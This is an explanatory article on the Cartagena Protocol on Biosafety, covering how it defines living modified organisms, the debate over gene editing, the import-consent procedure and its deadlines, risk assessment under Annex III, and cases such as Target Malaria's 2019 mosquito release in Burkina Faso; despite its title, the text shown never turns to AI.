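# The Cartagena Protocol's consent and liability rules for modified organisms, and whether they suit AI that can copy itself

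## What is the Cartagena Protocol, and which organisms does it cover?

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty about living modified organisms (LMOs), which are living things, such as insect-resistant maize, whose genes people have altered by modern biotechnology. Its main rule lets a country assess an LMO, and refuse it, before anyone first imports it for release into the environment. Governments adopted the treaty in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003. A later agreement, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, covers who must act when an LMO causes damage.

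### Origins, members and institutions

The Protocol belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty under which states agreed to conserve species and ecosystems, use them sustainably and share the benefits of their genetic resources. Article 19 of the Convention required its Parties (the states that have accepted the treaty, and the European Union) to consider whether they needed a separate protocol on the safe transfer, handling and use of LMOs. In November 1995 they decided to negotiate one, which took longer than planned. It is named after Cartagena, Colombia, where governments tried and failed to finish the text in February 1999, with grain exporters and likely importers disagreeing sharply over trade. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000) records that a working group held six sessions and that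 Juan Mayr Maldonado of Colombia then chaired three rounds of informal talks, the last a week before adoption. One reason the preamble gives for the Protocol is that many countries, particularly developing ones, had limited means of coping with the risks of modified organisms.

The Biosafety Clearing-House's official status list, *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, shows 173 Parties, made up of 172 states and the European Union. The most recent to join was Sierra Leone, in 2020. Another 25 countries on the list are not Parties. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified, while Australia, Russia and the United States never signed. These absences are awkward for a treaty about trade in modified crops because they include several of the world's largest crop exporters.

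Each Party names at least one competent national authority, which receives notifications about LMOs and decides on them. The treaty's governing body, the Meeting of the Parties, adopts decisions and guidance. Its full title is the "Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting of the Parties" because the Convention's conference also serves as the Protocol's, though only Parties to the Protocol take decisions under it. The twelfth meeting took place in Yerevan in October 2026, alongside the Convention's conference, and Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* lists risk assessment of LMOs and synthetic biology among the subjects on which delegates adopted decisions. The Secretariat, in Montreal, serves both treaties and runs the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online register of laws, decisions, risk assessments and contact points. Each country decides whether a particular modified seed may enter,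 and neither the Meeting nor the Secretariat licenses organisms.

### The objective and the precautionary approach

Under Article 1, the Protocol aims to help ensure an adequate level of protection in the safe transfer, handling and use of LMOs that may have adverse effects on biological diversity, "taking also into account risks to human health", with a focus on movements across borders. Article 4 defines the Protocol's scope in nearly the same words. Both articles put biodiversity first and add human health as a further consideration, so a modified crop that raised only food safety concerns would fit the treaty awkwardly.

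The Protocol's general duties also apply to activities within a Party's borders, including work in laboratories and fields. Article 2 requires Parties to ensure that any LMO is developed, handled, transported, used, transferred and released in a way that prevents or reduces risks to biological diversity. It also allows a Party to set stricter rules than the Protocol requires, as long as they respect the Protocol's objective and the Party's other obligations under international law.

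Article 1 also invokes the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under that principle, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Articles 10 and 11 of the Protocol apply the principle to imports. A Party may make an import decision to avoid or minimise an LMO's potential adverse effects even if it lacks scientific certainty about their extent.

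This rule is wider than the principle it comes from in that it requires neither a serious or irreversible threat nor proof that the measure is cost-effective. But it only permits Parties to take precautions, so one Party can lawfully refuse a maize seed that another lets in on the same incomplete data. Uncertainty does not excuse a Party from doing a risk assessment.

It is less clear how far a Party may use this permission against a trading partner. One recital of the preamble states that the Protocol does not change any Party's rights and obligations under existing agreements, which would include those on trade. The next states that the Protocol is not subordinate to other agreements. Together they leave open which treaty prevails in a conflict, probably because the negotiators could not have agreed on a text otherwise.

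### What counts as a living modified organism

Article 3 defines a "living organism" as "any biological entity capable of transferring or replicating genetic material", and expressly includes sterile organisms, viruses and viroids (tiny loops of naked RNA that infect plants). Viruses count, even though many biologists would hesitate to call them alive, because the test is whether something can copy genetic material or pass it on.

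A living *modified* organism is one with "a novel combination of genetic material obtained through the use of modern biotechnology". The Protocol defines modern biotechnology as either in vitro nucleic acid techniques (work on DNA or RNA outside a living body, including recombinant DNA and the direct injection of nucleic acid into cells) or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. In both cases the technique must overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and must not be one that traditional breeders use.

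Three cases show what the layers do.

- A viable maize kernel that carries a bacterial gene for insect resistance is an LMO. It can germinate, and every cell of the seedling will copy the new gene. This holds even if the buyer means to feed it to pigs. The intended use changes the procedure that applies to the shipment, but the kernel is an LMO either way.
- Flour milled from the same maize is not an LMO. Fragments of the bacterial gene may well survive in it, and a laboratory could find them, but flour can neither copy genes nor pass them on. In everyday speech both the kernel and the flour are "genetically modified", which is one reason to keep to the treaty's own term.
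- A mosquito that a company has engineered to be sterile is an LMO, although it will have no descendants, because Article 3 names sterile organisms. The inclusion makes sense, as the usual purpose of releasing sterile insects is to change a wild population. A mosquito that technicians have sterilised with radiation, an older method of pest control, falls outside, since nobody used an in vitro nucleic acid technique on it. Yet the two insects might do exactly the same thing in the field.

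The Protocol covers only items that meet every part of the definition. In a comment posted on the Biosafety Clearing-House, one participant in an online discussion on synthetic biology split the definition into separate tests and concluded that extracted or synthesised pieces of DNA fail because they are not living organisms. This was a personal view, though it follows closely from the Protocol's text.

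### Movement from Party to Party

The Protocol's import rules depend on a "transboundary movement", which Article 3 defines as the movement of an LMO from one Party to another. "Export" and "import" mean intentional transboundary movements. Modified maize seed that a firm ships from South Africa to Kenya is therefore an export under the treaty, because both countries are Parties, but the same seed shipped to Kenya from the United States, a non-Party, is not.

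A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Under the Protocol, the exporting state must notify the importing state, or require the exporter to do so, and must have a law requiring the exporter's information to be accurate. The United States never took on those duties. Kenya can still apply its own biosafety law to American seed at its border, but it has no claim against the United States under the Protocol.

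For the rules on unintentional movement (Article 17) and on dealings with non-Parties (Article 24), the definition also covers movement between Parties and non-Parties. Article 17 could hardly work otherwise, because wind and rivers carry seed and pollen into non-Parties as readily as into Parties.

### The dispute over gene-edited organisms

When negotiators wrote Article 3, genetic modification mostly meant transgenesis, the transfer of a gene from one species into another that could not have bred with it. Newer tools can make subtler changes. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, recounts that Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described the best known of these, CRISPR, in 2012. An enzyme cuts the DNA at a chosen place, the cell repairs the cut, and the repair often deletes or changes a few letters. Breeders can then remove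 the editing machinery by crossbreeding. The resulting plant has a small deletion and no foreign DNA, and a random mutation could have produced the same plant. This raises the question of whether it is an LMO.

Those who argue that the Protocol does not cover gene-edited organisms focus on the finished organism. Legal Planet's *Genetically modified organisms return to the international policy agenda* (2019) makes the general argument that traditional breeding could in principle have produced such organisms, so they do not clearly fall within some older legal definitions. Under Article 3, a deletion of three DNA letters is hard to describe as a new "combination" of genetic material. The organism must also *possess* the novel combination, and any inserted editing genes are gone by the time the seed leaves the breeder. And if ordinary mutation and crossing could have produced the same plant,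 it's not obvious which natural barrier the technique overcame.

There is also a practical argument. The European Network of GMO Laboratories reported in 2023 that analysis cannot distinguish an edited product from a natural or conventionally bred one if their DNA sequences are identical. A customs laboratory testing a grain sample therefore could not tell whether such a sequence came from editing.

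Those who say the Protocol covers genome-edited organisms focus on the technique used to make them. Article 3 requires a *novel* combination of genetic material and never uses the word "foreign". The word "including" shows that recombinant DNA and direct injection are only examples of in vitro nucleic acid techniques. The exclusion for traditional breeding also concerns techniques, and traditional breeders do not cut genomes at chosen sites. On this reading, an edited plant is covered even if breeding could have produced it. The argument is stronger when an editor changes several genes at once, because breeders might need decades to produce an equivalent plant, or might never manage it. Where tests cannot detect an edit, authorities can rely on records and labels.

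The structure of the definition somewhat favours the first camp, because its conditions are cumulative and an organism that fails any one of them is excluded. The key condition is the one about natural barriers. Editing as a method can plainly overcome the limits of natural reproduction and recombination, but many small deletions made with it do not. Article 3 does not settle whether the condition applies to the method or to the particular edit.

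State practice on gene-edited organisms is mixed. In 2018, according to Legal Planet, the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would not regulate gene-edited products beyond characteristics such as being a plant pest, but the United States is not a Party, so its choice is little guide to the treaty's meaning. In July of that year the EU's Court of Justice held that organisms from newer methods of mutagenesis could not be excluded from the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), though it was interpreting the EU's own definition, which is worded differently from the Protocol's. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) identified 15 topics from 12 countries' submissions where Parties might want further guidance for assessing the risks of LMOs, including genome-edited mammals for use in agriculture. This suggests that at least one of those countries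 regards some edited animals as LMOs, but the evidence is thin because a topic on a list is not a legal position.

The EU has since changed course for plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026, covers targeted mutagenesis (changes at chosen places in the genome) and cisgenesis (inserting genetic material that breeders could already have obtained by crossing). It sorts the resulting plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. Once an authority verifies that a plant qualifies, the EU's GMO laws no longer apply to it. The other plants it covers are category 2 and stay under those laws, with some adjustments. Edited animals and microorganisms remain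 entirely under the old rules. The European Commission gives 16 July 2026 as the date of entry into force and 17 July 2028 as the date the rules start to apply. Until then, every edited plant remains subject to the existing GMO laws.

The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* described this as a move from judging the process to judging the final plant, which is only partly right. The regulation still begins with a list of techniques, and a plant with intended herbicide tolerance, or one that produces a known insecticide, goes into category 2 however small the edit. The EU drew this line for policy reasons, and it cannot be used to interpret Article 3, because a plant's traits have no bearing on whether its combination of genes is novel. The recitals describe all plants within the regulation's scope as GMOs, including those in category 1, which they exempt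 because their risks are comparable to those of conventional plants.

This matters for the Protocol because the recitals include the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003), which implements the EU's Protocol duties on GMO exports, among the laws covered by the exemption. On the recitals' terms, from July 2028 a Spanish company could send category 1 wheat seed to a Party in Africa or Asia without the notification that the EU requires for other modified seed. If the importing Party considers the wheat an LMO, it will hold that the EU owed it a notice, and the EU can reply that the treaty never covered plants equivalent to conventional ones. The Meeting of the Parties could adopt a common reading of Article 3, but without one, each Party applies its own. The EU is to list category 1 plants in a public database and require a label on their seed, so importing countries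 will at least have a way to check which seed is edited.

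## How does a country consent to an import, or refuse it?

A Party accepts or refuses a first import through a procedure called advance informed agreement. Article 7 limits this procedure to living modified organisms (LMOs) meant for release into the importing country's environment, typically seed for sowing. Other rules cover grain for food, feed or processing, organisms in transit, and organisms bound for contained use (work in closed facilities).

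"First" means the first time a particular LMO enters a particular country, so a company does not have to repeat the whole procedure for every shipment. If Kenya approves an insect-resistant maize, it must state how the approval applies to later imports of the same maize. Article 12 lets Kenya require a new risk assessment for those imports.

### Notification and acknowledgement

The exporting state first notifies the importing country's competent national authority in writing, or requires the exporter to do so. Annex I of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), lists 15 items that the notification must contain. The notifier must describe the parent organism, the organism that donated the new genetic material, the modification, the technique and the resulting traits. It must also name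 any known centres of origin (for a crop, the regions where farmers first domesticated it, which often still hold its wild relatives) and describe the habitats where the organism might persist or spread. The list also includes the quantity, the intended use, an existing risk assessment, methods for safe handling and disposal, and a declaration that the information is correct.

Two of the items cover how other governments have treated the organism. The notifier must disclose the organism's legal status in the exporting country, including the reasons for any ban, and the result of any notification to other states. Without these requirements, a company could offer a seed that one country had refused to another country, whose authority would have to assess it without knowing of the refusal. Article 21 lets the notifier ask to keep some information confidential, but not the general description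 of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans.

The authority has 90 days from receipt to acknowledge the notification in writing. The acknowledgement must give the date of receipt, say whether the notification appears complete at first sight, and say whether the authority will proceed under its own domestic law or under Article 10 of the Protocol. Domestic law must be consistent with the Protocol, though the text doesn't specify which features of Article 10 it has to copy. It might be able to set a longer timetable, but it surely could not dispense with risk assessment.

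### The decision and its clock

If the authority proceeds under Article 10 and requires written consent, it has 270 days from receipt to send its decision to the notifier and the Biosafety Clearing-House. It can:

- approve the import, with or without conditions;
- prohibit it;
- ask for more relevant information;
- extend the period by a defined length of time.

Only approval and prohibition settle an import request. The authority must give reasons for every decision except unconditional approval. For example, it must explain an approval that requires farmers to plant a seed far from wild relatives. The exporter can contest these reasons, and other Parties can read them on the Clearing-House. The authority must base its decision on a risk assessment, and Article 23 requires Parties to consult the public before deciding, in accordance with their own laws.

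The following invented example shows how the time limits work. A South African company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in Kenya.

| Date | Day on the 270-day clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 0 | The Kenyan authority receives the notification. |
| 10 May 2027 | 70 | It acknowledges receipt, 20 days before the 90-day limit, chooses Article 10 and states that the seed may enter only with its written consent. |
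| 29 July 2027 | 150 | It asks for data on how far the maize pollen travels. The clock stops. |
| 27 September 2027 | 150 | The company sends the data. The clock starts again. |
| 18 January 2028 | 263 | The authority approves the seed with conditions and gives its reasons. |
| 25 January 2028 | 270 | The period would have ended. |

Without the request for data, the authority would have had to decide by 26 November 2027. The company took 60 days to reply, so the deadline moved by 60 days. This prevents an exporter from using up the authority's time by answering slowly. The wait can also be much longer than nine months, especially since Article 10 limits neither the number of requests nor the length of an extension.

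Under Article 12, the Kenyan authority may change its decision to approve the maize at any time in light of new scientific information about harm to biodiversity, taking human health into account. Within 30 days, it must inform the Clearing-House and earlier notifiers of that maize, and give its reasons. The company or the South African government can also ask for a review if circumstances have changed in a way that might alter the risk assessment, or if new scientific or technical information has appeared. The authority must respond within 90 days, with reasons. This review is the main remedy the Protocol gives a disappointed exporter, and it is carried out by the same authority that made the decision.

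### Whether silence can amount to consent

Two rules in Article 10 seem to contradict each other. Under paragraph 5, an importing Party does not consent merely by failing to communicate a decision within 270 days. Under paragraph 2(b), it may tell the notifier that the movement can proceed after "no less than ninety days without a subsequent written consent".

The order of the letters removes most of the conflict. Within the same 90 days it has for the acknowledgement, the authority must tell the notifier in writing whether the LMO has to wait for written consent or may enter once a waiting period has passed. An exporter that ships after the waiting period is therefore relying on express consent, which the authority gave in advance in that letter. An authority that never replies has given no such permission, and under Article 9 its failure to acknowledge the notification doesn't imply consent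 either. Article 10(3) also ties the 270-day decision to the case in which the authority has insisted on written consent, and the silence rule in Article 10(5) applies to that case.

If paragraph 5 overrode the waiting period, paragraph 2(b) would never authorise anything, and lawyers normally avoid reading a treaty in a way that leaves one of its provisions with no effect. One could still argue for the override, because paragraph 5 contains no exception.

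The text does not fix when the waiting period begins. If it runs from the authority's letter, the Kenyan authority could have used its letter of 10 May to let the seed in from 8 August. If it runs from receipt of the notification, the seed could have entered on 30 May, only 20 days after the letter. The first reading better fits the word "subsequent" and the evident purpose of the delay, which is to give the authority time to reconsider.

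The Protocol also leaves unclear whether the letter that starts the waiting period is a decision that needs a risk assessment. Paragraph 1 subjects "decisions" to the rules on risk assessment, while paragraph 3 uses the word for the four answers above. If the letter is not a decision, a Party could let an organism into its fields without assessing it, which would be hard to reconcile with the Protocol's objective. A careful authority would use the waiting period only for organisms it already knows well.

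The silence rule is justified because an authority with a handful of staff should not lose its power to refuse when it falls behind. Automatic approval would also favour exporters that sent many notifications at once. But the rule disadvantages exporters, and to some extent farmers who want the seed, because a government that would rather not defend a refusal can fail to answer. The duty to give reasons applies only to decisions, so the government never has to explain itself. It would be breaching its duty to decide within 270 days, but Article 10 sets no penalty for the breach.

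### Refusing on incomplete evidence

Article 10(6), the precautionary rule for this procedure, lets a country decide on an import even when it is uncertain about the extent of an LMO's possible harm to its biodiversity. If the Kenyan authority could not tell how badly the maize's insecticidal protein would harm a native moth, it could still refuse the seed, or approve it only for districts where the moth does not live. It could not use Article 10(6) to refuse the seed on the grounds that voters dislike modified food.

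A refusal must include reasons, so the authority would have to explain what harm it fears and what it does not know. Article 10(6) sets no minimum amount of evidence for the potential harm, and an exporter and a cautious authority are most likely to disagree on this point. The exporter can argue that uncertainty about the *extent* of an effect presupposes an effect that somebody can name. The authority can answer that not knowing the extent includes not knowing whether it is zero. I think the wording slightly favours the exporter because it requires a named harm, but it does not require the authority to show that the harm is likely.

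A precautionary refusal does not expire. The authority does not have to revisit it after a set time or fund the missing research, so in practice the exporter has to produce new data and ask for a review.

### Socio-economic grounds

Article 26 lets a Party take socio-economic considerations into account when it decides on an import, whether under the Protocol or under domestic law that implements it. The considerations must arise from the LMO's impact on the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, "especially with regard to the value of biological diversity to indigenous and local communities". The Party must also act consistently with its other international obligations, which for most countries include trade agreements.

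A community that breeds and sells its own maize varieties would have a good case if pollen from the imported maize could alter them, because the loss of income would follow from a change in biodiversity. Farm labourers who lose weeding work when their employers switch to a herbicide-tolerant crop would have a much weaker case, because their loss comes from a change in farming practice. The same is true of farmers who come to depend on a single seed company. A government may care more about these effects than about wild plants, but it would need another legal basis for acting on them.

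The precautionary rule in Article 10(6) is hard to apply to socio-economic concerns because it does not mention uncertainty about incomes or prices. A Party could argue that an uncertain ecological harm would have social consequences, but its argument would still depend on the ecological harm.

Article 26's second paragraph encourages Parties to cooperate on research into *any* socio-economic impacts of LMOs, including those they may not weigh in a decision under the first paragraph. In August 2026, delegates to one of the Convention's subsidiary bodies recommended more such research, covering livelihoods, food systems and traditional farming, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). At the same talks, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity wanted actual decisions on LMOs to incorporate Indigenous knowledge and socio-economic, cultural and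 territorial considerations.

### How Parties use the procedure

It is hard to tell how often anyone uses advance informed agreement. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* sets out 48 indicators for the latest official review, but none of them counts the Parties that have received notifications or separates decisions under Article 10 from decisions under domestic law. The closest ones measure the share of Parties that carry out risk assessments where the Protocol requires them, and the share of decisions on the Clearing-House that come with a risk assessment report. Neither shows whether the 270-day procedure has been used for a dozen kinds of seed or several hundred.

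A count of notifications would give only a partial account of import decisions. Article 9 allows an authority to use domestic law, and a country with a working biosafety law has little reason to run a second procedure beside it. Seed from non-Parties falls under domestic law in any case. Domestic law therefore probably handles a large share of import decisions, but the review does not measure that share.

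The Protocol has been hard to evaluate from the start. The first review was due in 2008, but the Meeting of the Parties later conceded in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Assessment and review (Article 35)* that it could not produce a meaningful evaluation, because it had no agreed method and too little experience of the Protocol. A method now exists, but it mostly measures institutions. During the August 2026 talks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the EU objected that the review had left out written explanations in the national reports. In response, delegates recommended that the Protocol's advisory Liaison Group look for ways to collect and analyse such material.

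The evidence on laws and institutions is better. Article 33 requires Parties to report on what they have done to implement the Protocol. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026), 135 Parties, or 78 per cent, had submitted their fifth national reports by June 2026, 119 of them by the deadline of 28 February. The other 38 Parties had not reported.

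The Committee was also handling the cases of 26 Parties, about 15 per cent of the total, that had failed to put in place the measures needed to implement the Protocol. Eighteen had submitted plans to fix this, and eight had not, although the Committee had asked them to. The number without any law may be slightly lower, because Kyrgyzstan has since reported adopting one, and Gambia and Somalia have reported partial measures.

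Not all of the other 147 Parties have working laws. Seven of them had reported partial measures but had published either nothing or only an early framework document. A Party may also have a law but lack the money to apply it. In a 2022 decision published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Meeting of the Parties welcomed the fact that almost all Parties had permanent biosafety staff. Yet at the 2026 talks Vanuatu, speaking for the Pacific small island states, said almost three-quarters of Parties had insufficient or no national resources for biosafety.

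Thirteen Parties, among them Algeria, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, had not provided information on a competent national authority, so an exporter could not look up where to send the notification that starts the procedure. The silence rule protects these countries in law, because an unanswered notification never becomes consent. But an importing country with no biosafety law may have no legal means of stopping a shipment at the port, because Article 25 defines illegal movements as those that break a Party's domestic measures to implement the Protocol.

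The Compliance Committee, which has 15 members drawn from five regional groups, can do little to force a country to comply. Article 34 requires its procedures to be cooperative, and the committee works mainly through letters, action plans, online meetings and offers of help. These have had some effect. The Meeting of the Parties cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea for failing to submit national reports. Belize and Libya have since filed theirs, with funding from the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Papua New Guinea still had not submitted its third, fourth or fifth report.

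Legislation has advanced more slowly, and the Committee acknowledged that its efforts there had produced "only limited progress". One reason it recognised is that the officials who draft biosafety laws do not control whether their governments adopt them. Yemen planned to have a law by the end of 2027, but said in its national report that conditions in the country had constrained progress. Six Parties (the Bahamas, Cabo Verde, Djibouti, Dominica, Kuwait, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) had repeatedly failed to answer requests for a plan. The Committee decided that it could do no more by letter and would invite their officials to an online meeting instead.

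## What must a risk assessment show before release?

Articles 15 and 16 of the Protocol and its Annex III set out how to carry out the risk assessment behind an import decision and what should follow from it, but each country decides how much risk to accept. The assessor must identify the harm the LMO could do, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and recommend whether the risks are "acceptable or manageable". The Protocol defines neither term, so two authorities can read the same assessment of the same maize and reach opposite decisions while both comply with the treaty.

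### Who does the work and who pays

Article 15 requires the importing Party to ensure that a risk assessment takes place. That Party may have the exporter carry it out and may charge the cost to the notifier. A poor country can therefore insist on a full assessment without paying for it.

The company with the most to gain from approval often produces the evidence. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Risk Assessment* offers some protection by requiring assessments to be scientifically sound and to draw on "other available scientific evidence" as well as the notification. An authority could not properly ignore a published study that contradicts the company's file. But nobody has to commission independent research, and an office with a few staff may not notice what a file omits.

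### The unmodified parent as a yardstick

Under Annex III, assessors should consider an LMO's risks in the context of the risks its unmodified parent poses in the same environment. All maize sheds pollen and all maize fields displace wild plants, so an assessment of modified maize should focus on the difference the modification makes, such as whether a gene for insect resistance would help a wild relative survive and spread.

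Comparing a modified organism with its unmodified parent is harder when there is no obvious parent, as with a bacterium that has dozens of genes from several species. It is also harder when the modification changes how farmers work. A herbicide-tolerant crop may be almost the same plant as its parent, but the spraying that goes with it changes which weeds and insects survive in the field. Annex III lists the intended use among the things an assessor should consider, which is a good reason to count the effects of spraying.

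Assessors must also work case by case, because the information they need depends on the organism, its use and the place that will receive it. A maize that raises few concerns in South Africa may need further study in Mexico, where the crop's wild relatives grow. These differences also limit how far an authority can rely on foreign data. A laboratory test of whether a protein kills honeybees is useful almost anywhere, but a field count of insects in Iowa is of little use for predicting effects on insects in a Kenyan field.

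Parties have not agreed on how to handle foreign data. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), a draft decision that a scientific advisory body sent to the Meeting of the Parties, invited countries to share their experience of using such data. One clause would have required a national evaluation, and confirmation that the ecological conditions are comparable, before a country accepted foreign data. That clause was in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on.

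### From hazard to overall risk

Annex III divides the assessment into six steps, which assessors follow "as appropriate":

1. Identify any new genetic or physical characteristics that could harm biodiversity in the likely receiving environment, taking human health into account.
2. Evaluate how likely each harm is, given how much contact the environment will have with the organism, and of what kind.
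3. Evaluate the consequences if the harm happened.
4. Estimate the overall risk from the likelihood and the consequences.
5. Recommend whether the risks are acceptable or manageable, and identify ways to manage them where necessary.
6. Deal with any uncertainty about the level of risk by asking for more information, managing the risk or monitoring the organism after release.

The annex contains no formula for the fourth step. Many regulators use a table that combines ratings such as "low" and "high", which is convenient but can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same score. In the fifth step, scientists are also asked to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which science cannot settle. They can estimate how many moths a crop will kill, but the judgement depends on how much a country values the moths and the harvest.

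Article 16 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* requires Parties to maintain ways of controlling the risks that an assessment identifies, and to impose measures "to the extent necessary" to prevent harm within the importing country. That wording supports a duty to act, but an exporter could also read it as a limit on how much a government may demand. Each Party must also try to ensure that any LMO, whether imported or developed locally, is observed for a period suited to its life cycle or generation time before anyone puts it to its intended use. That period might be a few months for a mosquito and decades for a tree.

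### Why missing knowledge proves neither risk nor safety

Under Annex III, assessors should not necessarily take a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus to indicate a particular level of risk, no risk, or an acceptable risk. Without this principle, a seed company could argue that its seed is safe because nobody has found any harm, and an opponent could argue that the seed is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe. Both arguments would be stronger when scientists had done less research.

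The word "necessarily" matters, because failing to find harm is some evidence of safety when the search was good. Suppose a laboratory feeds a new insecticidal protein to 30 caterpillars of a native moth and none dies. At 95 per cent confidence, the true death rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent (the usual rule is three divided by the number tested). If 300 are tested and all survive, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. An assessor should therefore report how thorough the search was as well as what it found.

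This principle in Annex III governs what an assessor may infer from a gap in the evidence. The precautionary rule in Article 10(6) is separate and covers what a government may do about that gap. An assessor can therefore honestly conclude that the level of risk is unknown and leave the decision to the government.

### Sterile mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

On 1 July 2019, Target Malaria released about 6,400 genetically modified male mosquitoes in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso. The research consortium, funded largely by the Gates Foundation, hopes eventually to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Because the insects had come from Imperial College London as eggs in 2016 for laboratory work, their release went through Burkina Faso's domestic law rather than the Protocol's 270-day procedure. The country's National Biosafety Agency approved it in 2018. The case still shows how the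 risk assessment steps in Annex III work.

The assessors compared the modified mosquito with unmodified *Anopheles coluzzii*, which already lives in the village and transmits malaria. Since any female might transmit the disease, modified or not, they had to ask whether the modified mosquito would spread more malaria or spread a different disease.

The main new characteristic was male sterility. The modified males carry a gene for an enzyme that cuts the X chromosome while they make sperm, and the embryos they father die. The obvious hazard was that a sorting mistake would release females with the males. Only females bite, and females of this strain are fertile, so they could bite people and pass on the gene. Scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, assessed the risks for the project's backers, including whether the gene could persist or spread in wild mosquitoes and whether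 the insects could transmit more disease.

The gene was unlikely to spread for long. On average, half of a modified female's offspring inherit it, and the sons that do are sterile, so only her daughters can pass it on. In a stable population, each female leaves on average one daughter that survives to breed, and that daughter has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. The expected number of modified females therefore halves each generation, even if the gene does them no harm. Ten stray females would leave on average five modified females after one generation and about 0.01 after ten.

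The consequences of a mistake also looked small. A handful of extra females would add little to the biting in a village with tens of thousands of mosquitoes, unless the modification made them much better carriers of disease. Low likelihood and modest consequences gave a low overall risk. The project managed the remaining risk by sorting the insects by sex, making a single small release and monitoring it.

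To monitor the release, the team marked the insects, released unmodified brothers alongside them for comparison, and tried to recapture both groups. The project's scientists reported in *Nature Communications* in 2022 that the modified males survived less well and travelled less far than their brothers. They estimated that the village had between 28,000 and 37,000 males at the time of the release, so modified insects made up at most about 19 per cent of the males. Poor survival was reassuring for safety, but it is a weakness in an insect that has to compete for mates.

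A release this small could not reveal rare effects or any effect on malaria, and Target Malaria had not expected it to reduce the disease. Its main value was to provide practice and data for later stages. Critics thought this a poor reason to expose villagers to even a small risk. Their objection concerns benefits and consent, which Annex III does not ask assessors to weigh.

In August 2025, soon after Target Malaria released a second strain whose males father mostly sons, Burkina Faso's military government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country. It had the insectaries sealed and ordered the samples destroyed. Local campaigners had been pressing for the project to be stopped, and the government did not publicly attribute any harm to the 2019 release. Article 12's conditions for changing an import decision did not apply, because the government was stopping activities inside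 its own borders. A favourable assessment had helped the project get permission but gave it no right to continue.

### The fight over common guidance

Annex III is about two pages long, and an inexperienced assessor could easily follow it and still not know what to measure. In 2008 the Meeting of the Parties set up an expert group to write a fuller "roadmap", and the group's guidance was ready by 2012. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* records that Parties commended its progress, on the clear understanding that the guidance "is not prescriptive and does not impose any obligations". In 2014 they invited countries to test it on real cases and arranged for experts to revise it.

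*Future Work On Risk Assessment Under The Biosafety Protocol Threatened* (Lim Li Ching, 2016) reported that Colombia, Brazil, the Philippines, Honduras and Iran led the opposition at the 2016 meeting in Cancún, both to the revised guidance and to keeping the expert group. Some Parties also complained that the Secretariat had published the guidance before the Meeting endorsed it. Lim wrote for Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy group critical of genetic engineering, so her account is partisan, though specific about who objected. The Parties then let the group lapse. Their decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2016), acknowledged its work as "having completed its mandate".

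Those who wanted guidance were thinking mainly of countries that had never assessed a living modified organism, and of organisms that few people had assessed. Third World Network has argued that risk assessment methods were developed mostly for land crops and leave large gaps for fish and microbes. It has also asked why any Party would block voluntary guidance that others want.

Industry groups and regulators with long experience of modified crops argued that adequate methods already existed. They also called the roadmap unscientific because it encouraged assessors to collect data on every conceivable effect without first establishing which data would change a decision. Each extra question costs the notifier money and delays a seed that farmers might want. The objection has some force, since a country such as Brazil, which has approved modified crops for two decades, has little to gain from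 a basic manual.

Voluntary guidance may not be harmless, even though it binds no one. Trainers build courses on it, and campaigners can cite a departure from it in court. A country that exports modified crops therefore has reason to care what regulators in importing countries are taught.

The guidance stayed voluntary because binding rules would have been very hard to adopt. The Meeting of the Parties decides by consensus in practice, so a few determined Parties can hold up a text. Binding rules would probably also have required an amendment to Annex III, and many governments that liked the guidance would not have accepted an international body dictating their assessments.

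### The 2024 guidance on gene drives

In 2018 the Parties agreed on criteria for choosing topics that might need further guidance. The first finished document to result covered engineered gene drives, which are genetic elements that more than the usual half of offspring inherit. Unlike the gene in the Bana mosquitoes, which would have dwindled by itself, a drive can become more common in each generation, so even a small trial may not stay contained.

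The guidance deals chiefly with mosquitoes and keeps the steps of Annex III. Under the guidance, assessors begin with problem formulation, in which they decide what to protect, such as a particular pollinator, trace each plausible chain of events from the release to harm, and turn each link into a testable hypothesis. They should also consider how far and how long the gene drive might spread, use models where field data cannot exist yet, move from the laboratory to the field in stages, and plan monitoring over a wide area.

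In Cali on 30 October 2024, the Meeting of the Parties adopted decision CP-11/7, which welcomed this guidance and invited governments and others to use it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024) also calls on them to consider related issues, including the traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities, when they make decisions. Users were to report on how useful the guidance was, and the Secretariat was to organise training if it had the money. The Parties also created a new expert group to consider which topics might need guidance next.

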